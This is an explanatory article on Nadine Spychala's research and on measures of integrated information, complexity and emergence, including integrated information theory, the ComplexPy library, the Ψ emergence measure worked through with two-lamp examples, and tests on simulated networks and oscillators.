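# Nadine Spychala's work on measures of integrated information, complexity and emergence

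## Who Nadine Spychala is and what question she works on

Nadine Spychala is a research software engineer at King's College London and a doctoral researcher at the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science, part of the University of Sussex. She has a background in psychology. Her doctoral project is about formulas that compute a number from a record of many variables over time, such as the activity of several brain regions. Some measure how complex a system is. Others measure emergence, the appearance in a whole of properties that its parts lack. Spychala tests these formulas on simulated data to guide their use on real data. According to her King's College London staff page, *Nadine Spychala*, she uses canonical models of complex dynamical systems, meaning standard simulated systems that researchers know well.

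Spychala studies which of these measures rise and fall when their own definitions imply they should. Brain recordings cannot answer this because nobody knows independently how integrated a given brain is, so a surprising value might reflect the brain or a quirk of the formula. In a simulation, the researcher sets how strongly the parts influence one another and how much noise each part receives, and can check the measure against those settings. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, call for this kind of validation because measures with the same purpose often move in different directions under the same change to a simple model. Spychala told the open-science mentoring programme Open Life Science in 2022 that she wanted an environment for testing different measures under the same constraints. One obstacle was that some existing code ran only in languages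 that require a paid licence.

### Mutual information, complexity and emergence

The measures are built on mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Mutual information is the average number of bits that knowing one variable gives you about another. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a neighbour carries an umbrella exactly when it rains. Seeing the neighbour then tells you whether it is raining, so the mutual information between umbrella and rain is 1 bit. If the neighbour gets it wrong on one in ten wet days and one in ten dry days, it drops to about 0.53 bits. If the neighbour decides by tossing a coin, it is zero.

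Mutual information is I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where the entropy H(X) is the initial uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left once Y is known. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* that the higher the mutual information, the better one variable predicts the other. For a system that changes over time, X can be its current state and Y its state a moment later, and mutual information then measures how well the current state predicts the later one. Mutual information is the same in both directions, and it doesn't show which variable, if either, acts on the other.

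A system is integrated when its parts act as a whole, like rowers pulling on the same stroke, and segregated when its parts act independently, like shoppers in a supermarket. Spychala calls a system complex when it is both at once. Her example is the brain, whose neurons jointly guide behaviour even though some regions deal mainly with language and others with movement. Strong coupling pushes a network towards complete order, while strong local fluctuations break it into unrelated pieces, and measures of neural complexity peak in between, according to *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models* (2025). Other researchers use the word more broadly. In *Measuring complexity* (2019), Wiesner and Ladyman treat complexity as a phenomenon with many features, including disorder, nonlinearity and self-organisation.

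Spychala uses "emergence" to mean that a collection of elements has a property that no single element has. The standard example is the moving shape of a flock of starlings. Complexity therefore concerns how the parts relate to one another, while emergence concerns how the large scale relates to the small. A marching band in perfect lockstep has a formation that no single marcher has, but it is hardly complex in her sense because it shows almost no segregation. She also holds that no single formula for emergence will suit every purpose, because the formula depends on the definition one starts from. Researchers have studied measures of complexity for decades, but measures of emergence are much newer, and she thinks they need extensive testing before anyone relies on them.

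### Integrated information theory

Part of this toolkit comes from a theory of consciousness. In 1998 the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed that every conscious experience is both unified and one of a vast number of possible experiences, and that the brain activity behind it should have both properties. Their notion of dynamical complexity is close to Spychala's definition. Tononi went further in 2004 with integrated information theory (IIT). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* summarizes IIT as the claim that consciousness is identical to a certain kind of information, measured by a quantity called phi (Φ).

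Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) present the current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from properties they take to be true of every experience: it exists, it exists for its subject, it is specific, it is unified, it has definite borders and it has an internal structure. From these they derive requirements for any physical system that supports an experience. The calculation treats all states of the system as equally likely beforehand, then measures how much the present state specifies about the states one step earlier and one step later, beyond what the parts specify when a partition separates them. Among overlapping candidate systems, the one with the highest value is the conscious one. Φ itself is a sum over that system's internal structure and gives the quantity of its consciousness.

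An older version of the theory, from 2008, has a simpler core, and Mediano and colleagues return to it in their study of complexity. It defines integrated information as the mutual information between the whole system's past and its future, minus the sum of the same quantity for each part alone. The full method uses the division into parts that makes this difference smallest, after a correction for lopsided divisions. For example, suppose two lamps each start on or off at random, and at every tick each copies the state the other had one tick before. The pair's current state determines its next state exactly, so it carries 2 bits of information about that next state. Neither lamp alone carries any information about its own next state, so the integrated information is 2 bits. If each lamp copies itself instead, the pair still carries 2 bits about its future, but each lamp alone carries 1 bit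 about its own, so the integrated information is zero.

### The strong and the weak reading

Adam Barrett, a Sussex researcher, argued for a "weak" form of integrated information theory (IIT) in a 2019 conference talk, *Integrated information theory perspective weak and strong versions*. He worked out the distinction with Mediano, Rosas and colleagues in *The strength of weak integrated information theory* (2022). Strong IIT, the theory as Tononi's group presents it, holds that consciousness *is* a maximum of integrated information in any physical system. Weak IIT treats measures of integrated information as practical tools that may track some aspect of consciousness in brains and help to explain it, without being either necessary or sufficient for it.

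Part of the case for the weak reading is mathematical. Strong IIT needs the probability of a system's next state given only its present state. Under the descriptions that modellers normally use, the brain's next state also depends on its earlier history, so the calculation has no unique answer. The calculation also needs a case where all states are equally likely, which has no meaning for a continuous quantity without fixed limits, such as voltage. Barrett and colleagues conclude that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system, and that the numbers researchers get from brain recordings are only proxies for it, which are weaker than approximations. Physicists can put a limit on the error when they use Newton's theory to approximate Einstein's prediction of a rocket's path, but no formula connects the brain measures to Φ, just as none connects gross domestic product to a country's standard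 of living.

The rest of the case concerns evidence from the perturbational complexity index, the best-known measure that IIT inspired. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain, record the electrical response at the scalp and count the distinct patterns in it, relative to random data with the same level of activity. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness. Mediano and colleagues accept this as support for a link between consciousness and activity that is both varied and widespread, but not for the whole of strong IIT. The method doesn't compare overlapping systems, and it perturbs only one site, whereas the theory requires perturbing every element. Barrett and colleagues add, fairly, that it is hard to imagine anyone inventing the index without some version of IIT. Anil Seth, also at Sussex, had defended the same priority in *Be careful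 what you measure*, a 2019 post on his blog NeuroBanter, where he explained that his group departs from "fundamental" IIT because it wants measures that work on data.

Tononi's side replies that such measures miss what the theory is about. In *Shannon information and integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) argue that mutual information measures correlation, whereas IIT is about causes. If two neighbours both watch the sky, you can use whether one carries an umbrella to predict whether the other does, although neither influences the other. To find a cause, one has to intervene by setting one unit and seeing whether another changes. Mutual information is also an average over all of a system's possible states, while an experience belongs to the system's current state. Finally, mutual information grows when one adds unconnected pairs of units, which add nothing according to IIT.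 This last objection applies to raw mutual information but not to the measure in the lamp example, which subtracts the parts' share and so already gives zero for unconnected lamps.

Newer methods split mutual information into pieces, separating information that several parts each carry (redundancy) from information that only the parts together carry (synergy). Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also find these methods inadequate, because they yield amounts and an ordering among them but no structure of objects and relations. According to IIT, that structure is what an experience feels like.

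Leung and Tsuchiya (2023), in *Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches*, raise a related worry from a more sympathetic position. Weak IIT keeps information and integration but drops the theory's other starting points, a selection they find arbitrary. On its own, "integration" can come to mean little more than correlation among parts. They propose dividing weak IIT into "aspirational" work, which stays as close to the original framework as practice allows and so can test it, and "IIT-inspired" work, which borrows the general ideas and develops them independently. Mediano and colleagues defend their selection by arguing that different brain regions encode the different contents of an experience, so a unified experience should require those regions to interact. This makes the choice less arbitrary than Leung and Tsuchiya suggest, but it doesn't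 explain the structure of experience.

The objection is serious for a theory of what experience is, because the measure leaves out causes and structure. Most of it doesn't apply when the measure is used only to describe how a simulated network behaves, since there is no experience to explain. The point about causes still applies, because a measure based on correlation might count the effect of a shared input as integration. Simulations are well suited to catching this error because the researcher knows how the network is wired.

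Judging by what she does, Spychala's work belongs near the weak reading of IIT. She calculates statistics from time series, checks them on simulated systems and wants them to be useful in empirical research, none of which requires Φ to be consciousness. The closest published description is the "pragmatic" IIT that Mediano and colleagues propose for complex systems in general, which sets aside the question of consciousness. She does not use the label "weak IIT" on her homepage or in her 2022 interview, though some developers of measures do. *When Wholes Resist Decomposition*, a 2026 paper, places its measure close to weak IIT and does not claim that it equals Φ. The label would cover only part of her subject, since measures of emergence apply to flocks and crowds as readily as to brains.

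### Her public record

Spychala's published journal papers come from earlier work with researchers in Oldenburg and Bonn and concern the experience of one's own body. *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Debener and colleagues, 2018), a review she co-wrote, covers the feeling that a limb is one's own and the feeling of controlling an action. As first author, she then reported an experiment on stroke rehabilitation in *Exploring Self-Paced Embodiable Neurofeedback for Post-stroke Motor Rehabilitation* (Spychala, Debener and colleagues, 2020). Nine stroke patients and nine healthy people tried a robotic hand connected to electrodes on the scalp, which opened or closed when software detected that the participant was imagining the movement. Most participants gained some control but nobody gained a high level, and the patients did about as well as the healthy participants.

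Before her doctorate, she also began studying information integration in variational inference, a technique that approximates an intractable probability distribution with the closest match from a simpler family. She describes this work as ongoing.

She worked on her software for measuring complexity and emergence in 2021 and 2022, during the fourth round of the Open Life Science programme. By the end of the round, her code could apply one or several measures to one or several datasets with a single command, although only one measure of emergence was ready. She had not yet produced teaching materials or a version that didn't need MATLAB, a commercial language. The work led to ComplexPy, an open-source library that she dates to 2025.

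After the mentoring programme, Spychala held two fellowships. The first, from the Software Sustainability Institute, began in 2023 (*Fellow Detail*). She used it to teach software development to research communities she belongs to, and it led to a Python tutorial for that year's Artificial Life conference. The second ran from June to August 2024 at PIBBSS, an initiative that looks for parallels between natural and artificial intelligence in the hope of making AI safer. The programme for its closing symposium lists a talk by her on 12 September about formal approaches to emergence for AI safety (PIBBSS, 2024).

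Searches of PubMed, preprints and the web found no paper or thesis in which Spychala reports results on measures of complexity or emergence. The published findings on how these measures behave come from other researchers, several of them also at Sussex.

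## The measures in her software and how they are calculated

### ComplexPy

Spychala's main public contribution is ComplexPy, a Python library she worked on during her doctoral project. Researchers who propose a measure usually publish their own code for it, so the existing programs are in separate repositories and several programming languages. Comparing two measures means getting both programs running and giving them the same data and settings, which is work Spychala wants to spare other researchers.

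A user supplies functions that generate or load the data, functions that compute the measures, and lists of settings for both. The command `compute_emergence` runs the functions with every combination of settings. For example, one line of code can produce 300 results from ten coupling strengths, ten noise levels and three time lags. Spychala told Open Life Science that the output stores the results with their settings, so users can easily find and plot interesting cases.

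So far the documented functions compute only one measure, whole-parts emergence, written Ψ (psi). `shannon_wpe` calculates it from ordinary mutual information, and `phiid_wpe` calculates it from a decomposition of that information into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Spychala plans to add measures of complexity and two more measures of emergence (dynamical independence and G-emergence). She also plans to add simulated networks of eight nodes, Kuramoto oscillators (a standard model of oscillators that can synchronize) and tools for loading real data. She has not yet released a numbered version.

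The library also still needs MATLAB, so users need a paid licence. During the mentoring programme, Spychala spent about three months getting the MATLAB code for one measure to run from Python. Her reviewers urged her to translate the code into Python, which she still plans to do. She set out to build a broad comparison of measures, but for now ComplexPy is a tool for studying Ψ under many conditions.

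### Integrated information

Ψ has the same form as the older measure of integrated information, Φ, which is easier to understand first. Write X for the present state of a whole system, X′ for its state one step later, and X₁ and X₂ for its two parts. The "whole-minus-sum" version of Φ is

Φ = I(X;X′) − [I(X₁;X₁′) + I(X₂;X₂′)]

This is the 2008 definition described earlier, written in symbols. The system has only two parts, so it can be divided in only one way and there is no need to search for the best division. Other versions of Φ exist, and Mediano, Seth and Barrett found in *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) that six of them give different results in simulations.

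### Testing for emergence

Φ compares a system with its parts but doesn't involve any large-scale property, such as the centre of a flock. In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) start from such a property, a macroscopic variable V. The parts must determine V, apart from possible noise, so anyone who knew the state of every part would learn nothing more about the system's future from V. V can still carry information about that future that no part carries on its own, and Rosas and colleagues then call V causally emergent.

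Their practical test is

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′)

Ψ is the information V carries about its own future minus the sum of the information each part carries about V's future. If Ψ is above zero, V is causally emergent.

A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence but not necessary, because redundancy among the parts can bring Ψ to zero or below even when emergence is present. Suppose the centre of a flock of ten birds carries 1 bit about its own future, and every bird carries the same 0.3 bits about that future. Each bird then lacks at least 0.7 bits of the centre's information, so the centre is emergent. But the formula subtracts the same 0.3 bits ten times, which gives Ψ = 1 − 3 = −2.

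Researchers accept this weakness because Ψ takes little computation. It needs only the relation between V and one part at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the number of parts, while the number of pieces in a full decomposition grows faster than exponentially. However, the user must propose a V to test.

Rosas and colleagues add two companion quantities:

Δ = maxⱼ [I(V;Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ′)]

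Γ = maxⱼ I(V;Xⱼ′)

Δ (delta) tests for downward causation, in which the large scale predicts the future of a part better than the parts do separately. Here "max" means the highest value across the parts. A positive Δ is sufficient for downward causation, but Δ, like Ψ, can miss real cases. Γ (gamma) is the most information V gives about the future of any single part. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, V predicts its own future but not that of any part, which Rosas and colleagues call causal decoupling.

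A system of two lamps illustrates how Δ differs from Ψ. Let V be the parity of the lamps, which is whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even. At each step, the first lamp is on if the previous parity was odd and off if it was even, while a coin toss sets the second. The current parity determines the first lamp's next state, which neither lamp predicts alone, so Δ is 1 bit. But the coin toss makes the next parity random, so Ψ is 0.

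With observational data alone, all three quantities describe prediction. They support claims about causation only if the probabilities come from interventions or the researcher has measured every relevant variable.

### A worked example with two lamps

The table compares four rules for two lamps, each on half the time. It gives Φ, then Ψ with V as the complete state of the pair, then Ψ with V as the parity. All values are in bits.

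| Rule | Φ | Ψ, V = pair | Ψ, V = parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the parity persists; the rest is random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The lamps swap states | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unconnected lamps keep their states | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lamps that always match keep their states | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Under the first rule, a step with exactly one lamp lit leads to another step with exactly one lit, but which lamp is lit is random. The pair carries 1 bit of information about its future, the parity, and neither lamp alone carries any of it. All three measures therefore equal 1.

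The swapping lamps, the earlier example of integrated information, have a Φ of 2 because Φ includes information that moves from one lamp to the other. The swap creates no new collective information, and Ψ for the pair is zero. Each lamp carries 1 bit about the pair's next state, and subtracting both from the pair's 2 bits leaves zero.

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, make the same point with three systems that Φ alone cannot distinguish, because it is exactly 1 bit for each. In one, the second lamp copies the first and a coin toss sets the first. Another is the system used above to illustrate Δ, and the last keeps only the parity.

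Both measures can be negative, for example when two lamps always match. The pair then carries only 1 bit about its future. Each lamp carries that same bit, so the formulas subtract it twice and give −1. The parity of matching lamps is always even, so it carries no information and its Ψ is 0.

For the unconnected lamps, Ψ is 0 when V is the pair but 1 when V is the parity. The parity never changes, because neither lamp does, yet you cannot work it out from one lamp. Γ is also 0, so the parity passes the test for causal decoupling although the lamps never influence each other. This follows from the definition, but few people would call it emergence. A positive Ψ therefore does not show that the parts interact, and a report of Ψ means little unless the researcher explains which V they chose and why.

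The result also depends on the choice of parts. You could describe the same two lamps by their parity and the state of the first lamp, which together also fix the whole state. If these are the parts, one part already predicts the parity perfectly, and Ψ for the parity falls from 1 to 0. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues accept this dependence in *Greater than the parts* (2022), arguing that a theory of how parts relate to wholes should give a different answer when the parts change. That is reasonable for birds, which are obvious units, but less reassuring for systems whose division into parts is partly a matter of convenience.

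### Splitting information into pieces

Correcting the negative values requires measuring redundancy separately. Williams and Beer proposed a way to do this, called partial information decomposition, in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). It splits the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: redundancy, synergy and the unique information that each source carries alone. Mediano and colleagues illustrate this with eyesight. You can see colour with either eye closed, so information about colour is redundant, but part of your sense of depth comes from combining the two eyes, so that information is synergistic.

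Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) applies the same split to both the past and the future. Each of the four kinds of information in the past can turn into any of the four kinds in the future, which gives 16 pieces. When the lamps swap states, information unique to one lamp becomes unique to the other. When only the parity persists, synergistic information stays synergistic. ΦID can therefore distinguish systems that have the same Φ.

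It also explains the negative values. Φ contains the synergistic pieces and the information that moves between parts, but it subtracts the piece that is redundant in both past and future. If that piece is larger than the others together, Φ falls below zero. Mediano and colleagues add it back to get a corrected measure:

Φᴿ = Φ + minᵢ,ⱼ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ′)

The added term is the smallest amount of information that either part carries about the future of either part. For the matching lamps it is 1 bit, which raises the result from −1 to 0. For the other three rules it is zero, so their values stay at 1, 2 and 0. The swap still counts as 2 bits of integration, so you have to look at the individual pieces to separate movement from synergy.

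Partial information decomposition gives numbers only once the researcher has chosen a formula for redundancy. Together with ordinary mutual information, it then supplies 15 equations for the 16 unknown pieces. To get the sixteenth equation, the researcher has to extend the chosen formula to cover past and future at once. The corrected Φ above uses minimum mutual information, proposed by Adam Barrett in 2015, which defines redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any source carries about the target. ComplexPy's documentation also lists common change in surprisal, which Robin Ince introduced in 2017, as an option. According to *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), this measure counts sources as redundant when they all make a given outcome more expected, or all make it less expected.

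The unconnected lamps show how much this choice can matter. If the target is the next state of the pair, each lamp carries 1 bit about it. Barrett's minimum mutual information therefore gives a redundancy of 1 bit, even though the two bits concern different lamps. Ince's common change in surprisal gives zero, because the lamps' contributions don't overlap. The synergy is then 1 bit with minimum mutual information and zero with common change in surprisal.

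Rosas and colleagues prove that a system can have emergent features exactly when its parts carry synergistic information about its future, provided that the decomposition has certain basic properties. The parity of the unconnected lamps has a Ψ of 1, but their synergy is zero when calculated with Ince's common change in surprisal. Ince's formula therefore cannot have all the properties that the proof requires, and users of `phiid_wpe` should be wary of applying the theorem to its results.

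No redundancy formula is generally accepted. Mediano and colleagues note that some of the properties researchers want from one are incompatible. They compare choosing a formula to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, where the researcher should check whether the conclusion holds under a different choice. They did this for the corrected Φ on 1,053 real and simulated datasets, and found a rank correlation of 0.95 between the results from Barrett's formula and Ince's. The earlier version of their paper, *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021), used Ince's formula for its main results, and the 2025 version used Barrett's. The correlation is good evidence that the corrected Φ is robust. It is weaker evidence about measures of emergence, since the two formulas also give the same corrected Φ for the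 unconnected lamps but completely different values for their synergy. Researchers are still comparing redundancy formulas, most recently in *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026).

In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) apply a similar correction to Ψ. If all n parts of a system share some information, Ψ subtracts it n times instead of once, so their first correction adds it back n − 1 times. In the flock of ten birds, this adds 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 bits and raises Ψ from −2 to 0.7, exactly the amount of information that no single bird carries. Further corrections deal with information shared by all parts but one, then all but two, and so on, and require increasing amounts of computation.

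Unlike the original Ψ, the corrected version depends on the redundancy formula. With Barrett's formula, the correction raises Ψ for the pair of unconnected lamps from 0 to 1. The correction makes the test more sensitive, but the test can then indicate emergence where the original indicated none and the parts do not interact.

### Other definitions of emergence

The two measures of emergence that Spychala plans to add rest on different ideas. Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, ask whether a macroscopic variable follows laws of its own. It is dynamically independent if, once you know its history, the history of the parts doesn't help you predict it any better. In symbols, with a minus sign marking past states, the condition is

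I(V;X⁻|V⁻) = 0

The quantity on the left is the transfer entropy from the parts to V, and it measures how far V is from independence. A galaxy's total momentum is an example of an independent V. If no outside force acts on the galaxy, its momentum stays constant, so knowing the position of every star would not improve a prediction of that momentum.

Unlike Ψ, this condition compares V with the complete state of the parts. It therefore rules out downward causation, because V can never add information to the complete state. Barnett and Seth also want to find suitable variables by searching through many candidates, whereas a user of Ψ has to propose one. *Software in the natural world* (2024) points out that pure noise can satisfy their condition, because nothing helps to predict noise. A dynamically independent variable is therefore not necessarily predictable.

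The G in G-emergence, an older measure by Anil Seth, refers to Granger causality, the idea that one series influences another if its past improves the prediction of the other. According to *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), G-emergence requires both that the large scale help to predict itself and that the parts help to predict it. Dynamical independence requires the parts to contribute nothing to that prediction. A variable that scores perfectly on one measure can therefore fail the other, so they are useful to compare in one library.

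The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues introduced the term "causal emergence" in 2013, before Rosas and colleagues gave it a different meaning. Hoel merges a system's detailed states into broader ones and checks whether causes and effects become more certain. In Hoel (2025), *Causal Emergence 2.0*, a level of description scores highest when every state leads to one definite next state and no two states lead to the same one. Emergence is the gain in this score from the detailed level to a broader one.

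The lamps that keep only their parity have four detailed states, each of which leads to one of two states at random. Their score is 0.5 out of 1. If you merge the four states into "odd" and "even", each leads to itself with certainty and the score rises to 1, a gain of 0.5. Hoel's original measure, effective information, multiplied the score by a term for the number of states. It would be 1 bit at both levels, indicating no emergence, which illustrates his complaint that it missed real cases. The new version follows a single path from detailed to broad descriptions, and *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends it to all of a system's levels.

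Hoel's approach and Ψ give different results for the unconnected lamps. Every detailed state leads to itself with certainty, so Hoel's score is already 1 and merging states cannot raise it. There is therefore no emergence under his theory, while Ψ for the parity is 1 bit.

Hoel objects that measures such as Ψ and dynamical dependence rest on mutual information, which changes with the data even when the mechanism stays the same. The last two rows of the table support his objection. Each lamp keeps its state in both rows, which differ only in whether the lamps started out matching, yet Φ is 0 in one and −1 in the other. Three years earlier, Mediano and colleagues had pointed out in *Greater than the parts* that a researcher can also calculate their quantities from the results of interventions and then interpret them causally. This is practical in a simulation, where the researcher can start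 the lamps in every possible state equally often. It is much harder with a brain, because recordings usually show only the states the brain happened to be in.

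## What tests on simulated systems have shown

### What a simulation can settle

Researchers can test a measure of integration by strengthening the connections in a simulated network. If the measure stays flat, it does not measure integration as it was defined to. Such a test cannot show that a measure tracks consciousness, because nobody knows whether a simulated network is conscious.

A researcher can set a simulated network's coupling to 0.4, but no independent calculation gives the network's "true" complexity. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand how a good measure should behave, and someone who disagrees with that expectation can draw a different conclusion from the same results.

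In *current research highlights*, Seth names Spychala alongside Lionel Barnett, Adam Barrett and Fernando Rosas in the Sussex work on measures of causality, emergence and complexity. Pedro Mediano and colleagues have published two studies of the models she plans to add to ComplexPy, which are eight-node networks and Kuramoto oscillators. Neither study is hers, but they show the difficulties that tests like hers are likely to encounter.

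### Six measures on small networks

The first study, by Mediano and colleagues, compares six measures on autoregressive networks. In such a network, each node's next value is a weighted sum of the current values plus random noise:

Xₜ₊₁ = AXₜ + εₜ

The matrix A contains the weights, and ε is Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. A and the noise distribution determine all the statistics that the measures need, so the researcher can calculate them without estimating them from a limited sample.

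The simplest case has two nodes. Each weights its own value and the other's equally, and the noise in the two nodes can be correlated, as if it came from a common source. Stronger coupling makes the nodes more integrated, while more correlated noise makes them more alike and so, in a sense, less segregated. A measure of complexity should rise with the coupling and fall with the noise correlation.

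| Measure | What it calculates | With more correlated noise | With stronger coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Predictive information lost by splitting the system | Falls below zero | Rises or falls |
| Stochastic interaction | Uncertainty gained by splitting the system | Rises without limit | Rises |
| Integrated synergy | Predictive information available only from the parts together | Falls to zero | Rises |
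| Decoder-based Φ* | Information about the past lost by ignoring links between parts | Falls to zero | Rises |
| Geometric Φ | Distance to the nearest model with no connections between parts | Stays the same | Rises |
| Causal density | Average information transfer from one part to another | Falls to zero | Rises |

Only integrated synergy, Φ* and causal density pass both tests. (Integrated synergy is a different quantity from Ψ, the measure of emergence in ComplexPy, although its usual symbol is a small psi.)

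Φ fails because its formula subtracts information twice when both nodes carry it. With every weight at 0.4, the pair carries 0.737 bits about its own future, whatever the noise correlation. If the noise is independent, the nodes' separate information about their own futures totals 0.613 bits, so Φ is 0.124 bits. As the noise correlation approaches 1, the nodes become identical and each one alone carries the full 0.737 bits. That amount is then subtracted twice, so Φ approaches −0.737, just as it was −1 for the matching lamps. A noise correlation of about 0.15 is enough to push Φ below zero.

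Stochastic interaction avoids negative values but has a worse problem. It equals Φ plus the mutual information between the parts at a single moment, and this mutual information grows without limit as the nodes become identical. The measure therefore counts a shared input as integration, the error that critics of correlation-based measures worry about.

Results from two-node networks don't always hold for eight-node networks. Mediano and colleagues repeated the test on an eight-node network that a search algorithm had tuned for high Φ. Φ no longer went negative, and integrated synergy rose slightly with noise correlation instead of falling. On random eight-node networks, Φ* also rose with noise correlation. Causal density fell with noise correlation in all three tests. Mediano and colleagues recommend further work on integrated synergy, Φ* and causal density, but causal density was the most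 consistent of the three. It is also the only one of the six measures that did not develop from IIT.

#### Wiring

Mediano and colleagues then compared six wiring patterns, all with independent noise. A one-way ring, in which each node influences only the next, came first or second on all six measures. A network with every node connected to every other came last on every measure.

The way the researchers scaled the networks explains much of this apparent strong agreement. They adjusted the weights so that, without noise, the most persistent pattern of activity in any network would shrink to 90% of its size at each step. In the ring, this gives each node one strong link with a weight of 0.9. In the fully connected network, it gives each node seven weak links of about 0.13. The ring as a whole then carries 9.6 bits of information about its future, and the fully connected network only 1.3. Splitting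 the ring into two halves cuts two links and loses 2.4 bits, so the ring's Φ is higher than the total predictive information in the fully connected network. With a scaling of 50% instead of 90%, two networks tuned for high Φ overtake the ring.

The published rankings give another reason for caution, because measures that behave differently can rank networks by complexity in the same order. Integrated synergy ranks the six networks in the same order as plain mutual information between past and future, which doesn't measure integration. Causal density and stochastic interaction also share a ranking, although they respond in opposite ways to a common input and only one of them passed the two-node tests.

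None of the rankings resembles one based on the wiring diagram alone. Network scientists often look for "small-world" structure, which combines tight local clusters with short paths across the whole network. The one-way ring comes last by that standard. The measures may miss something about structure, but it seems fairer to conclude that a complicated wiring diagram doesn't guarantee complex activity, since the measures describe what the network does over time. That also means they can't replace a map of the connections.

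#### Random networks

The last test used random networks with varying numbers of connections and averaged each measure over 50 networks at every setting. All the measures except geometric Φ were highest at an intermediate density. They fell at high density, again because of the scaling, which weakens each connection as more are added.

Mediano and colleagues also plotted the measures against the average correlation between nodes. A measure of complexity should peak between the extremes of independent nodes and nodes that move together. Integrated synergy, Φ*, geometric Φ and causal density peaked at intermediate correlations. Stochastic interaction mostly increased with correlation, and Φ mostly decreased. The networks were spread fairly evenly over the range of correlations, so the peaks don't come from having more samples in the middle.

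No two measures agreed across all these analyses, so a finding that "integrated information went up" in real data means little without the name of the measure. For example, in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026), simulated agents learned to minimise free energy, roughly the mismatch between an agent's internal model and what it senses. Lower free energy was associated with some measures of integrated information but not all.

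### Comparison with the Φ of the theory

The six measures describe a system's ordinary activity, whereas Φ in IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory, depends on what would happen if one set the system and each of its subsets to every possible state. Calculating this Φ takes so much computation that Mediano and colleagues left it out. They warn against treating the six measures as approximations of it, because these measures differ so much from one another even on simple networks.

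In *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (2019), André Nilsen, Bjørn Juel and William Marshall compared the Φ of IIT 3.0 with measures that are easier to compute. They used random networks of three to six on-off nodes, small enough to calculate Φ exactly. One of the easier measures, Φ*, had a rank correlation of about 0.82 with the highest Φ that a network reached in any of its states. The easier measures were better at identifying networks with low Φ than those with high Φ.

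Φ* matches a network's highest Φ better than the warning might suggest, which counts in its favour. But integrated information theory assigns consciousness to a system in its current state. Nobody can repeat the test on a network of realistic size, because computing the exact Φ for one is infeasible.

### Oscillators and cellular automata

Autoregressive networks are linear: doubling the input doubles the response. They cannot switch between distinct patterns of activity, as brains do. A later study by Mediano and colleagues therefore turned to Kuramoto oscillators, each of which has a phase θ, like the position of a hand on a clock. The phases change according to

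dθᵢ/dt = ω + (1/κ) Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − α)

Here ω is the natural speed, K is the strength of each connection and κ is a scaling constant. The phase lag α shifts the point at which two oscillators stop pulling on each other, and changing α moves the network between order and disorder.

The network had eight communities of 32 oscillators. Connections were stronger within a community (0.6) than between communities (0.4), where only about one in eight of the possible connections existed. Mediano and colleagues ran 1,500 simulations of five million steps, each with a different phase lag. They reduced the activity to eight on-off series that recorded whether each community's synchrony was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means perfectly in step. They then calculated the corrected Φ, which adds back redundancy.

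It was zero when the oscillators were out of step, peaked during the transition to synchrony and shrank again as the whole network synchronized. The peak occurred where communities kept drifting in and out of synchrony, a behaviour known as metastability.

Part of this result was guaranteed, because if all eight communities stay below the threshold, the record contains only zeros and any measure based on mutual information is zero. The width of the peak is more informative, because it shows that variety in the synchrony patterns was not enough to produce a high corrected Φ. Variety was high over a fairly broad range of phase lags, but the corrected Φ was high only in a narrow band at the centre. The results also held for a wide range of thresholds, which matters because the choice of 0.8 was arbitrary.

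The same study looks at cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. Some rules produce small patterns that survive as they move along the row and interact when they meet. Researchers regard these patterns as a simple form of computation spread over many cells. High integrated information was also characteristic of these automata. The fields that study oscillators and automata usually rely on separate tools, so finding the same signature in both is a good argument for using integrated information outside consciousness science. However, the study follows only one measure across the different systems, and the other five might not have shown the same peaks.

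### Tests of emergence

To try out Ψ in *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas and colleagues chose two systems where most people would say they can see emergence.

One test system was Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which patterns of five live cells, called "gliders", can travel across the grid. Rosas and colleagues simulated collisions between such patterns and used the types of pattern present as the macroscopic variable. Ψ was positive, so the types before a collision gave more information about the types afterwards than the cells did when taken one at a time. Γ, the information the types gave about the future of any single cell, was close to zero. By their definitions, the patterns are emergent and causally decoupled from individual cells.

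The result is as hoped, but a positive answer was expected in this test. The parity of two unconnected lamps also has a positive Ψ and a Γ of zero. To trust the measure, one also needs to test it on cases where it should stay low.

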